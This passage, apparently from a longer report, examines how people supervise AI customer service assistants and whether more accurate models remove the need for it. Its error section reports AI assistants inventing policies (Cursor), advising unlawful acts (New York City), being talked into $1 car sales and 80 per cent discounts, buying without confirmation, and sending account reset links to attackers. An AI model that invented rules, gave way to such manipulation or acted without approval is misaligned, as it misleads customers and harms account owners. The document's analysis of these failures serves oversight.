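# Human supervision of AI customer service assistants, and whether more accurate models make it unnecessary

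## How human supervision of service assistants began and the forms it takes

A customer service assistant is software that talks with customers on a company's behalf, by chat or phone. It answers questions about orders, bills and passwords, and some can also change a booking or activate a product. Companies that use one have usually kept people working alongside it, often the same customer service workers (representatives) who used to answer the questions. Supervision means any arrangement that lets a person prevent, correct or discover the assistant's errors.

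That definition covers arrangements that differ greatly in cost and in what the supervisor can do. A person who approves every reply can stop a mistaken promise of a refund before the customer reads it, while a person who reads a sample of last week's transcripts can only discover such promises afterward and get somebody to fix the problem. So whether better software makes supervision unnecessary depends partly on the arrangement and partly on what the assistant can do.

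### Three kinds of assistant

The oldest kind of service assistant works from a list. In *Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, Kraus, Oshrat and colleagues (2023) trace rule-based conversation programs back to the 1960s and find them still common in commercial use. In the usual modern version, the company's staff list the requests that customers make (called "intents"), give sample phrasings for each, and attach a reply or a procedure. When a message arrives, the software scores how well it matches each request. In Dialogflow, Google's tool for building assistants, scores run from 0.0 for complete uncertainty to 1.0 for complete certainty (Google Cloud, *Intent matching*). If the best score reaches a set threshold, the customer gets the reply attached to that request; otherwise, the customer gets a stock response. Kraus and colleagues use a variant in their own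 system that matches the customer's question to a store of earlier questions and returns the answer on file.

Either way, the assistant picks its answer from a set that existed before the conversation, so it can't invent a policy. Its typical error is to give a correct answer to a question the customer didn't ask.

The second kind of assistant composes its answers with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore write new sentences. Software first searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the customer's message, and the model then writes a reply from those passages. This adds two sources of error, because the search can find the wrong passage and the model can write something the passage doesn't support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, warn that tools built on language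 models produce false or misleading information unpredictably. The wording is usually fluent whether or not the content is right, so customers have little to help them spot an error.

The third kind also acts on accounts, by calling functions, which are small programs that look up an order, cancel a subscription or send a payment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Future of Customer Service Is AI-Human Collaboration* describes an early example from the satellite radio company SiriusXM. Its assistant finds the customer's account from a phone number, waits while the customer checks that the car has a clear view of the sky, and connects to the system that sends activation codes to the radio. An error by this kind of assistant can mean a wrongly canceled subscription or a wrong payment, which an apology doesn't reverse.

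People supervise these assistants in five main ways, and the differences lie in what the person sees and how early they can step in.

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | When they can act | Errors they can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden operator | The user's request, and often the software's proposed reply | Before the reply or call goes out, or during the call | Nearly any error they notice |
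| Transfer below a match score | A conversation in which the software found no good match | After the software has failed | Further errors in that conversation, but none that scored above the threshold |
| Approval of drafts | The customer's messages and a suggested reply | Before the customer sees the reply | Any error in the draft that they notice |
| Live monitoring | The conversation as it unfolds | During the conversation, often after a wrong sentence has gone out | Later errors, and actions not yet complete |
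| Checks afterwards | Transcripts or recordings | Hours or weeks later | Repeats of the same error with other customers |

### Operators behind the software

Some of the best-documented early supervision was of personal assistants, which run errands for a technology company's users. They are closely related to customer service assistants, and their history is useful because reporters eventually obtained figures from the companies.

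Facebook launched M inside its Messenger app in August 2015. A few hundred people in San Francisco could ask it to book a table, order flowers or argue with a cable company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software proposed a response to each message, and a contractor sent it if it made sense or wrote a new one if it didn't. Big Medium, quoting a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a slightly different account, in which a person invisibly took over when the algorithms could not work out what the user wanted. M may have handled some requests one way and some the other.

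The contractors also helped train the software as they corrected it. Each approval or rewrite gave the software feedback on which replies were good, and Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* describes how Facebook also recorded the steps contractors took to research an answer or make a phone call. The company hoped this record would let the software do the same work with less help, or none.

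Fortune (2015) doubted from the start that human staff could support M if it were offered to all 700 million Messenger users. M stayed with a small group of testers throughout, as CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) notes, and Facebook closed it in January 2018 after more than two years of round-the-clock staffing. Media reports later estimated that people had carried out around 70 per cent of M's tasks. That estimate can't be converted into an error rate, because contractors also did tasks the software could not attempt, such as making phone calls.

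Google's Duplex had a narrower job, telephoning restaurants and hair salons in a synthetic voice to make bookings for users of Google's phone assistant. Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote in *Google Duplex* that it completed most of its tasks without human involvement, and that when it detected one it could not complete, such as an unusually complex appointment, it signalled a human operator to finish it. A year later, Google told New York Times reporters that about 25 per cent of calls started with a person, and that a person intervened in about 15 per cent of the calls that started with the software. The software therefore handled about 64 per cent of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). The reporters' article also ran in The Sunday Guardian as *Google’s Duplex uses AI to mimic humans (sometimes)*.

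Duplex looked worse in the reporters' own tests, where people made three of the four successful bookings. But that is a very small sample. If 36 per cent of calls involved a person, at least three out of four would do so by chance about one time in seven.

Leviathan and Matias described the human operators in Google's original announcement of Duplex, though Google did not disclose how often they worked. *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019), a trade-press article, wrongly complained that Google had never indicated that people were involved.

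Some of those operators handled requests from the start rather than making up for mistakes. According to Android Authority (2019), a request went to a person before any call took place if the name looked like a prank, the phone number was from outside the United States, or the restaurant was inside a hotel. Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, told the New York Times that the company was not aggressively trying to remove people because that could make the calls worse for business owners.

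Hidden operators returned in 2026 with Muse, a personal assistant from Meta (formerly Facebook) that can phone businesses on a user's behalf. In September, Meta turned on a "human concierge" test for half of its employees, which let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who placed the call. Reuters obtained internal posts about the test, and The Business Times published its account as *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. A Meta vice-president wrote that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent, compared with a "lower percentage" for calls by the software.

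The figure is striking, but it is weak evidence because the reported posts give no number for the software and no definition of success. They also show that the software's mistakes did not cause all of the gap. One employee who had Muse call his insurance company reported that the people there kept hanging up when they heard that the caller was AI, which they would have done even if the model had been flawless.

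The human callers also caused problems. CNA's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent Muse* describes how the app shows the user a summary and a transcript after a call. One employee reported that a transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference. Others objected that private information might reach call centres. Meta withdrew the feature for the time being, and the vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure had been "a miss".

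Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes a worry about press coverage along the lines of "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans". Companies have a motive to say little about the workers who support their assistants. Facebook had likewise declined to say how many workers supported M. Published figures on human involvement are therefore scarce and usually come from the companies themselves.

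### Transfer below a match score

Involving an operator in most requests is expensive. Supervision is cheaper when the assistant matches each message to a list of requests, because the company can use the match score to decide which conversations need a person.

In one version of Dialogflow, the threshold is 0.3 unless the company changes it, according to Google Cloud, and a lower score triggers a "no-match event". This event does not automatically bring in a representative. Google Cloud's *Default intents* shows that the standard first response is to ask the customer to repeat what they said. The company has to decide how many such failures to allow before a representative takes over. Kraus and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with whether software could detect from a customer's voice that they are losing patience. Tools from Cognigy, another supplier, add a second,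 lower threshold. When a score falls between the two, the assistant asks the customer to check whether it understood them correctly.

Whether a conversation is transferred depends on the score, which measures how closely a message resembles the sample phrasings. Suppose a customer writes "I need to stop my card" because a thief has it, and the software matches this to a request to close the account with a score of 0.8. If that is above the threshold, no representative sees the conversation. Raising the threshold would catch more such cases, but it would also send representatives many conversations that the software had matched correctly.

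*Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2018 set of slides by Beaver, explains the appeal of the method with the example of a cash machine. The machine can't confidently read 5 per cent of cheques and prompts a person to type in the amount, so 95 per cent machine effort and 5 per cent human effort yield 100 per cent successful deposits. This result requires the machine to read every other cheque correctly and the person never to mistype. If the machine confidently misreads two cheques in every hundred, the success rate is 98 per cent at best, and the person has no way of noticing the errors.

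The representative who takes over from the assistant also has a harder job, because the assistant has already handled the easy questions. Kraus and colleagues expect the remaining customers to arrive irritated, some sceptical of the assistant from the beginning and others tired of starting over. They recommend that the representative have the customer's details at hand before asking for anything.

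A second group of people dealt with confident mismatches. They read conversations afterwards, looked for messages that the software had misunderstood, and helped to improve the list. This took a great deal of reading. *Automated Conversation Review to Surface Virtual Assistant Misunderstandings* (Beaver and Mueen, 2020) describes software that picks out the conversations most likely to contain a misunderstanding, so that reviewers can start there. Beaver's employer, Verint, builds assistants for other companies. Using the company's own figures, Beaver and Mueen report that their system had been in production for over three years, saved roughly $1.5 million a year in human labelling costs, and shortened the time it took to improve an assistant. Such a review comes too late to help the customer who got the wrong answer, but it might help the next customer who uses the same phrasing.

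### Drafts that a representative approves

Language models made practical another division of labour, in which the representative holds the conversation and the software suggests what to write. M had used the opposite arrangement, in which the software dealt with the user and contractors supported it.

The most thorough study of the arrangement is by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, economists who obtained records from a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. The company's representatives, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat in sessions that averaged about 40 minutes. A system built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies and links to internal documents, which only the representatives could see. It had been further trained on the company's past conversations, with extra weight on those of its best performers. Representatives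 could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The system offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people were available to train the staff and the budget was limited. Representatives on the same team therefore got access in different months, and this made a comparison possible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the equation

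y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the performance of representative i in month t, and AI_it equals one once that person has the tool. The term δ_t absorbs whatever affected everyone in a given month, such as tax season. α_i absorbs lasting differences between one representative and another, X_it accounts for how long the person has been in the job, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. β is then the effect of the tool. It has a causal reading if people who got the tool early would otherwise have followed the same path as people who got it late.

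The data covered 5,172 representatives and 3 million chats. Access to the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent, from a starting average of 1.97. Most of the gain came from speed, as the average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter and representatives handled more chats at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change, and customer satisfaction did not change. With the tool, the least skilled fifth of representatives solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no clear gain in problems solved per hour, and their solution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

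*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, cites a later study by Zhang and Narayandas in which suggested replies again made responses faster and also improved customers' mood.

Representatives followed 38 per cent of suggestions on average, either copying the text or typing something very similar. A representative may reject a good draft because they have already started typing, so the other 62 per cent aren't necessarily all errors they caught. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that giving the representative the final say makes off-topic or incorrect replies less likely to reach customers, but their study didn't measure this. It compares people with the tool to people without it, and the software never answered customers by itself, so the data can't show how many bad replies human approval stopped.

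Representatives followed more of the software's suggestions over time. The most skilled increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although their conversations had become slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that top performers may stop making the effort to write their best answer when an adequate one is already on the screen. If so, the approval step became weaker among the people best able to improve on the suggestions.

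### Live monitoring and takeover

A person can also watch an assistant at work and step in when it goes wrong. Leviathan and Matias describe how Google used this method to prepare Duplex for a new type of call. Experienced operators followed the calls as the system made them and could change its behaviour in real time. They stopped supervising once the system performed at the desired level.

This is one of the clearest early statements of the idea that supervision is temporary and can be removed once the software is good enough. Leviathan and Matias do not say what the desired level was or how Google measured it. The 2019 figures show that people were still making or intervening in about a third of Duplex's calls a year later, for a mixture of reasons, so human involvement continued after training supervision ended.

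Alibaba has since had representatives supervise a service assistant in a similar way. The weakness of monitoring is that the person often notices a mistake only after the customer has heard or read it. This may matter little on a booking call, because the operator can correct the date before anyone hangs up. It matters more when the assistant acts on accounts, since a payment may go through before a supervisor has read the message announcing it. Companies can add a delay or a confirmation step, which makes monitoring more like approving drafts.

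Outsiders can't always tell which arrangement a company uses. When the AI search company Perplexity launched a shopping feature in 2024, a spokesperson acknowledged that people gave it "occasional support", partly to avoid buying the wrong product. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, notes that the company did not disclose how often people intervened or whether they watched transactions as they happened.

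### Checks after the conversation

Managers also review human representatives' conversations afterwards. At the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers met weekly with each representative to go over selected chats, but could give feedback on only a small fraction of the conversations. Companies now review AI assistants' conversations in the same way.

A reviewer can see more of how an assistant produced its answer than a manager could see of a human colleague's reasoning. *Review and understand the conversation*, a guide from the voice assistant supplier PolyAI, describes a screen where the reviewer can play the recording and display, for each turn, which function the assistant called, which topics it retrieved and which of those it cited. This often lets the reviewer tell whether the search or the writing caused an error, and so what to fix.

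However, as an assistant improves, reviewers learn less from a random sample about the errors that remain. A reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations is practically certain to find an error if the assistant goes wrong in one conversation out of twenty. If it goes wrong in one out of a thousand, the chance is about 18 per cent, and the reviewer would have to read roughly 3,000 conversations to raise it to 95 per cent. One solution is software like Beaver and Mueen's, which chooses the conversations to read and works to the extent that the remaining errors resemble the ones it was built to find.

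### Transfers that are not supervision

Many conversations reach a person even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody is checking the assistant's work. For example, an assistant may correctly work out that a customer is owed a 400-dollar refund, but the company lets its software pay out no more than 100 dollars. The assistant then transfers the customer to a representative, who issues the refund. This is supervision only if the representative examines the claim and may refuse it. Otherwise, the representative is involved because the software lacks permission to act.

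This difference changes the remedy, because a more accurate model would not prevent the transfer of the 400-dollar refund. The company could end that transfer by raising the limit, and its containment rate (the share of conversations that end without reaching a person) would go up with no change in how often the assistant is right. A rising containment rate is therefore poor evidence that a company needs less supervision. Permission was also missing when the insurer hung up on Muse, though in that case the insurer withheld it.

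The distinction is not always clear, because companies often withhold permission for fear of mistakes. Shivam describes OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 product that fills in forms and orders groceries through a web browser. It could hand control back to the user when it met a problem it could not resolve, and it used human safeguards for higher-risk actions. Such a limit is supervision if the person who takes over reviews what the software proposes to do. If the company would keep the limit even for an assistant that never made mistakes, the limit serves some purpose other than accuracy.

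### The argument for doing without supervision

Google's practice with Duplex was to supervise it until the quality was good enough and then stop. The same reasoning could apply to service assistants in general. Language models have improved a great deal since 2018, and companies such as the Swedish payments firm Klarna have tried to run customer service with far fewer people. If this reasoning is sound, the industry can now stop supervising its service assistants.

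The conclusion that more accurate models make supervision unnecessary needs four premises. The first is that supervision began as a check on errors. The record supports this only in part, since M's contractors corrected replies but also produced training data, and some of Duplex's operators dealt with suspected pranks. The second is that models will be as accurate with real customers as they are on developers' test cases, but real customers may behave quite differently. The third is that supervision costs more than the errors it prevents, which can be false even when errors are rare, if a few of them are expensive enough. The fourth is that supervision still serves only to catch errors, though it may have acquired other uses since it began.

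1. Supervision existed to catch the assistant's errors.
2. More accurate models make fewer errors in live service.
3. The errors that remain cost less than supervising the assistant.
4. Supervision serves no other purpose.

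## The errors that supervision was there to catch

An AI assistant can mishandle a customer's request to return a kettle in several ways. It may mistake the message for a question about repairs. It may invent a 14-day limit on returns, or correctly quote last year's limit from a page nobody has updated. It may accept the return and then send the refund to the wrong card. A better language model would prevent the errors that come from the model, but not those that come from what the company gave it to work with. It therefore helps to know which errors supervisors were there to catch, and what causes each one, before asking how much more accurate models have become.

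### Misread requests

Assistants that work from a list typically err by misreading a request. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which collects the public's complaints about banks and lenders, describes a costly example. Some bank chatbots recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular wording. A customer who writes "I never bought this" instead of "I want to dispute a charge" may just get the transaction details again. People with limited English are more likely to have this problem.

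Banks have legal duties to handle disputes, so the misreading can do more than waste a few minutes. Mondaq's legal commentary *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that an assistant's mistake can make a company miss the deadline for handling a dispute.

Language models cope with many more phrasings, but they still misread people. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* describes a February 2026 test in which a writer asked Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, for the price of a product. Olive checked whether the product was in stock and explained the pickup fees. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

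The usual sign that an assistant has misread a message is that the customer asks the same thing again in different words. A representative who reads the message next to the reply can often see the error without looking anything up, so having representatives approve drafts should catch most misreadings, and live monitoring should catch many. Transferring conversations to a representative when the match score is low misses the misreadings that score high. An assistant built on a language model may not produce a score, in which case the company needs another signal to decide when to transfer.

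### Invented policies

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a program that helps people write code, asked customer support why it logged them out when they switched between devices. An emailed reply from "Sam" said this was expected behaviour under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). eWeek quotes the reply as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

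There was no such policy, and Sam was software. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Goldman calls this a wave of cancellations but gives no number, so the cost to the company is unclear.

A language model works by predicting the next word, so it can produce a specific explanation even if the company's documents contain nothing about logouts. Device limits are common enough in software to sound right. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes assistants filling gaps with "invented answers that sound like policy". Cursor's customers also got the answer from the company's own support address, where someone would normally check whether a policy was real.

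A reviewer can check whether a policy is invented by looking for a document that supports it, if the software displays the passages the assistant used. An experienced representative approving Sam's draft would probably have stopped it, but a newcomer might well have let it through, since a newcomer could easily be unaware of a real new policy. Live monitoring would have helped little, because the whole error was in one email.

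An error is harder to spot when the policy is real and only one detail is wrong. Air Canada's assistant told a passenger about a real bereavement fare but misinformed him about when to apply for it. The airline had to compensate him, according to *Искусственная помощь* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Mondaq adds that an assistant can describe a rule correctly and still misapply it to a particular customer. A supervisor can catch that error only by checking the customer's circumstances as well as the rule.

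### Outdated documents and unlawful answers

An assistant that repeats a document faithfully is only as correct as the document. Olive, the Woolworths assistant, drew attention in 2026 for talking to shoppers about its "mother". Comments from a company spokesperson suggest that people wrote these lines several years earlier for an older system with fixed replies. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, the software produced a matching "fun fact". Woolworths removed the script after customers complained.

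Olive's talk about its mother was harmless, but it also gave wrong prices for basic items. Mint's article attributes the wrong prices to a weak connection between the language model and the current price list. This is the writer's own diagnosis, as Woolworths' explanation covered only the old script. If it is right, a model with perfect command of language would still have quoted the wrong prices.

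New York City's chatbot for business owners gave more dangerous answers. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's software and more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The following March, The Markup (2024), a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. For example, it told landlords that they did not have to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Guidance from the NYC Commission on Human Rights (2023) lists these vouchers as a legally protected source of income.

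The full investigation, republished as The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), found similar errors on several other subjects. According to the chatbot, restaurants could refuse cash and employers could take their workers' tips. Offenhartz (*New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024) asked more questions a few days later and was told that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

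Quartz pointed out that the city's own website gave the correct rule on vouchers, so a wrong document didn't cause that error. The search may never have reached the right page. A notice told users that the chatbot drew on information from the Department of Small Business Services, while the guidance on vouchers came from a different city body. The search may also have found the page and the model contradicted it. These faults need different repairs, and the published answers aren't enough to tell which one occurred.

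To catch this kind of error, a reviewer has to compare the reply with current law or policy. Comparing it only with its source would miss a reply that accurately repeats an outdated page. The reviewer therefore has to know the subject. When Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal aid organisation, tested the New York chatbot herself, she soon found that it also told users that landlords could lock out tenants and charge any rent they liked. An ordinary representative approving drafts might have missed all of these errors.

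Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, saying that it needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Officials strengthened the warnings, corrected some answers and apparently limited the questions it would answer. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it would save around half a million dollars (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Mamdani was explaining a budget gap that he blamed on Adams, and the article includes no new tests of the chatbot, so his remark is poor evidence of how accurate it had become by then.

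### Customers who talk an assistant out of its instructions

A language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's messages as the same kind of text, and its developers train it to help whoever is writing. A determined customer can therefore sometimes get it to follow their wishes over the company's. In December 2023, pranksters got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell vehicles for a dollar, an incident The Markup mentions in its New York investigation. In January 2024, a customer of the British parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising DPD. The company disabled the chatbot shortly afterwards.

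According to Mint, the DPD customer was at first trying to find a missing parcel and couldn't get help. Transferring him to a representative at that point would probably have prevented the poem.

Vedomosti reported a case involving more money, at a small British online shop whose owner had a chatbot answer customers between six in the evening and nine in the morning. The chatbot ran for six months without trouble before a customer persuaded it to offer 25 per cent off and, an hour later, 80 per cent. The customer ordered £8,000 worth of goods and paid a fifth of that. When the owner woke up, he cancelled the order and refunded the money, and the customer threatened to sue. Vedomosti doesn't name the shop, so the story is hard to check.

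If it happened as described, a person watching the conversation would have had an hour to notice that the customer kept repeating the same request and the assistant kept conceding more. The owner's check the next morning still saved the goods, but left him with a possible lawsuit. A discount limit in the payment system would have been cheaper than either, and would have blocked any larger discount whatever the customer said.

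The number of such errors depends on how many people try to cause them, and people try harder when there is something to gain. An assistant may therefore do very well with ordinary customers for months and then fail repeatedly once somebody finds a method and shares it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measurements, so a good result on them wouldn't rule out such failures.

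### Wrong actions on an account

An assistant changes an order or issues a refund by filling in details for the company's other software. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants on this work in an imaginary shop and airline. To process a return for the shop, the assistant has to supply an order number, a list of items and a payment method.

The shop's software blocks some mistakes. For example, it returns an error if the assistant enters a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. The airline's baggage allowances vary by passenger, but its software accepts whatever number of paid bags the assistant enters, so only the model's reading of the rules protects the passenger from an overcharge.

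One of the test customers wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer would prefer whichever saves more money. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. An assistant that makes the exchange without comparing the two costs the customer $12.40, and the customer can no longer make the return instead.

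The conversation might look normal after such a mistake, with a polite request and a polite confirmation. The error shows up in the account, so Yao and colleagues compare the shop's records after each test with what they should contain. An assistant can also report an action that never took place. In a complaint that the CFPB published, a bank customer described being promised twice in chat, a week apart, that the bank would open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. No dispute appeared either time. The complaint doesn't make clear whether software or people wrote the messages, but a reviewer who read only the chat would have missed the failure in either case.

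Wrong refunds by live assistants seldom become public, perhaps because customers who get too much money have little reason to complain. Rabanser and colleagues cite a related case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web browsing assistant, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Supervision of actions works best when somebody approves them before they take effect. Checking them afterwards is useful mainly when the company can reverse them.

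### Disclosure of another customer's data

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Attackers then used it to take over other people's accounts. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that 20,225 Instagram accounts were potentially compromised. It says the system skipped a verification step for six weeks and so sent password reset links to people who did not own the accounts.

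The scale is well documented. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, also gives a figure above 20,000, and Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta disclosed the number in a formal letter about the data breach. The reports differ on other details. Whittaker describes months of abuse rather than six weeks. An early report, Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), said the attack worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but Whittaker limits it to accounts without that protection. A Meta vice-president announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue.

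The assistant's error here was sending the link, which exposed the owners' private information. An assistant can also disclose data more directly, by looking up the wrong customer and reading out their order or address. Companies can prevent much of this by giving the assistant access only to the records of the person who has logged in. Meta couldn't restrict its assistant this way because people who are locked out of their accounts can't log in, so protecting the accounts depended entirely on the verification step.

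Each of these conversations could look like a routine request from a forgetful user, and the clearest sign that it wasn't may be a complaint from the real owner. Having a representative approve each reset would have helped only if the job included checking the person's identity. If the software had already done that check, the representative would have had little to add.

### No way to reach a person

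The CFPB calls it a "doom loop" when an assistant keeps repeating unhelpful answers and never offers a representative. This usually happens when the assistant can't solve the customer's problem and the company hasn't given it a rule for what to do next.

In a complaint from July 2022, a customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the assistant kept sending them in circles. The customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another person received a debt collection notice for money they didn't owe. The company's chat repeatedly told them to log in, but they had never had an account. An assistant that understood the message better would not have helped this person much unless it also had somewhere to send them.

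These complaints give only one side's account and can't show how common the problem is among the 98 million people who used US banks' chatbots in 2022. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 78 per cent of people who had used a chatbot needed to deal with a person after it failed to help them, but gives no details of who took part. Much of the industry was still using simple rule-based assistants at the time, and the CFPB has since marked its announcement of the report as archived.

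The signs that an assistant has failed to transfer a customer who needs a person are repeated replies, requests for a person, and conversations that end with nothing solved. A company can easily overlook them if it judges its assistant by the containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a person, because that rate includes customers who give up. A supervisor monitoring live conversations can catch the error if they can step in without waiting for the assistant to transfer the customer. Reviewers can find it afterwards by checking abandoned conversations.

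The CFPB suggests that replacing people with software can be a deliberate way to raise revenue, since software may be less likely to waive a fee or negotiate. Mondaq also warns that an assistant may receive a message that triggers a legal process and never send it to the department that has to act on it. The customer may not know that they needed a person.

### Why customers miss a fluent wrong answer

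When an older assistant replied "I did not understand", the customer knew it had failed and could rephrase the question or call the company. In effect, customers did part of the supervising for free.

When a language model gives a fluent wrong answer, nothing in the wording shows the customer that it is wrong. The New York chatbot's page had a small note about possible errors and suggested checking answers against the links provided, but The Markup found that the chatbot often provided none. Business owners were using the chatbot because they didn't know the rules, so they would have had trouble noticing a false one. The CFPB cites a comparison of three early chatbots, including ChatGPT, which found that they often made errors that some users could not detect.

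Customers may also become less careful as assistants improve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that users were fairly sophisticated about where mistakes were likely, but he worried that they would apply less and less of their own judgment as models got better. If they do, customers' own checking will become a weaker safeguard as companies come to rely on it.

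This could cancel out some of the gains from a better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old assistant fails in 10 per cent of conversations and customers notice nine out of ten failures. Unnoticed failures then occur in 1 per cent of conversations. If a new assistant fails in only 4 per cent of conversations, but customers notice just a quarter of those failures, the rate of unnoticed failures triples to 3 per cent even though the total failure rate has fallen by more than half.

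Cursor's customers caught the false policy, but they were programmers who could all see the problem and discussed it in public. A shop's customer who is wrongly told that the refund deadline for a kettle has passed is more likely to accept the answer and keep it.

### One fault in thousands of conversations

A representative who misremembers a rule misleads only the customers they serve, and a colleague may remember it correctly. An AI assistant answers everyone from the same documents and instructions, so a fault in one of them affects every customer who asks about the subject it covers.

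The New York chatbot's answers varied somewhat. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers. But when ten members of staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand. An error rate much below three in four on that question is therefore unlikely, even if the chatbot was far better on other subjects.

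An average error rate hides this pattern. Two assistants could each handle 100,000 conversations a month and go wrong in 1,000 of them, an error rate of 1 per cent. The first might make 1,000 unrelated mistakes, while the second, because of one outdated page, gives the wrong deadline for returns to all 1,000 customers who ask about it. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations from either assistant has about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Correcting the errors they find would fix only a tiny part of the first assistant's problem, but updating one page would fix all of the second's.

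Checking answers afterwards is therefore much more useful for shared faults than for scattered ones, provided the reviewer recognises that the answer is wrong. If the Meta fault did last six weeks, it affected an average of about 480 accounts a day, so finding it a week earlier would have spared thousands of people. Mondaq points out that a company that discovers one wrong answer may also have to find out whether other customers received it.

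Human representatives can notice a fault that recurs across conversations without being assigned to look for it. A representative who hears the same complaint ten times in a morning will probably mention it to a manager. An AI assistant normally starts each conversation with no knowledge of the others, so the company has to arrange for a person or other software to check for faults across them.

### Which errors a better model should reduce

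One way to sort these errors is to ask whether a careful new employee would have made them with the same documents, account access and rules for transferring customers. A better model could in principle avoid the errors that the employee would avoid, but to prevent the others, the company has to change something other than the model.

| Error | What a better model could do | What it would leave for the company to fix |
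| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread request | Recognise more ways of asking | Requests for which the company has provided no answer |
| Invented policy | Admit that the documents contain no answer | The missing document |
| Outdated or unlawful answer | Use a correct document properly | Documents that are wrong, missing or out of date |
| Giving way to a customer | Keep to its instructions more often | Limits on discounts and payments that no other software enforces |
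| Wrong action on an account | Enter the right details and ask before acting | Software that accepts harmful entries |
| Disclosure of data | Recognise some suspicious requests | Identity checks and limits on access |
| No way to reach a person | Notice sooner that it can't help | Transfer rules, and enough staff to take over |

The careful employee wouldn't have made up Cursor's login policy or agreed to sell a car for a dollar, but they would have given customers last year's return deadline if the handbook listed no other. They might also have sent Meta's reset links if the system had left out the verification step and shown them nothing suspicious.

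Most of the errors came partly from the model and partly from the information it had. Cursor's assistant invented a policy, but it also lacked information about the logout bug, and a short note to support staff about the bug might have prevented the reply without any change to the model. The city of Los Angeles took a different approach to its chatbots. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated their content and did not use large language models. This rules out invented answers but limits the range of questions the chatbots can answer.

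A better model can make a company's own errors harder to find. If a company document still lists last year's deadline, a model that follows its documents more closely will repeat that deadline more consistently. A reviewer who checks replies against their sources will find fewer discrepancies and record an improvement, even though customers are still getting the wrong date.

The published cases can't show how many everyday errors a careful employee would also have made, because reporters mostly write about errors that are strange, funny or very large. A company could work this out from its own conversations by reviewing each error that its supervisors caught.

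## How far success rates on customer service tasks have risen

Few companies publish reviews of that kind. Most of the public evidence that assistants now make fewer errors comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Researchers can run the same tasks on each new model and compare the scores. But the second premise of the argument for dropping supervision is about live service, so it also matters how closely the tasks and the customers in them resemble real ones.

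Sierra, a company that builds customer service assistants for other businesses, has published a series of these benchmarks since 2024. The first was τ-bench (tau, for "tool, agent, user"), the test with the imaginary shop and airline.

### How τ-bench marks an attempt

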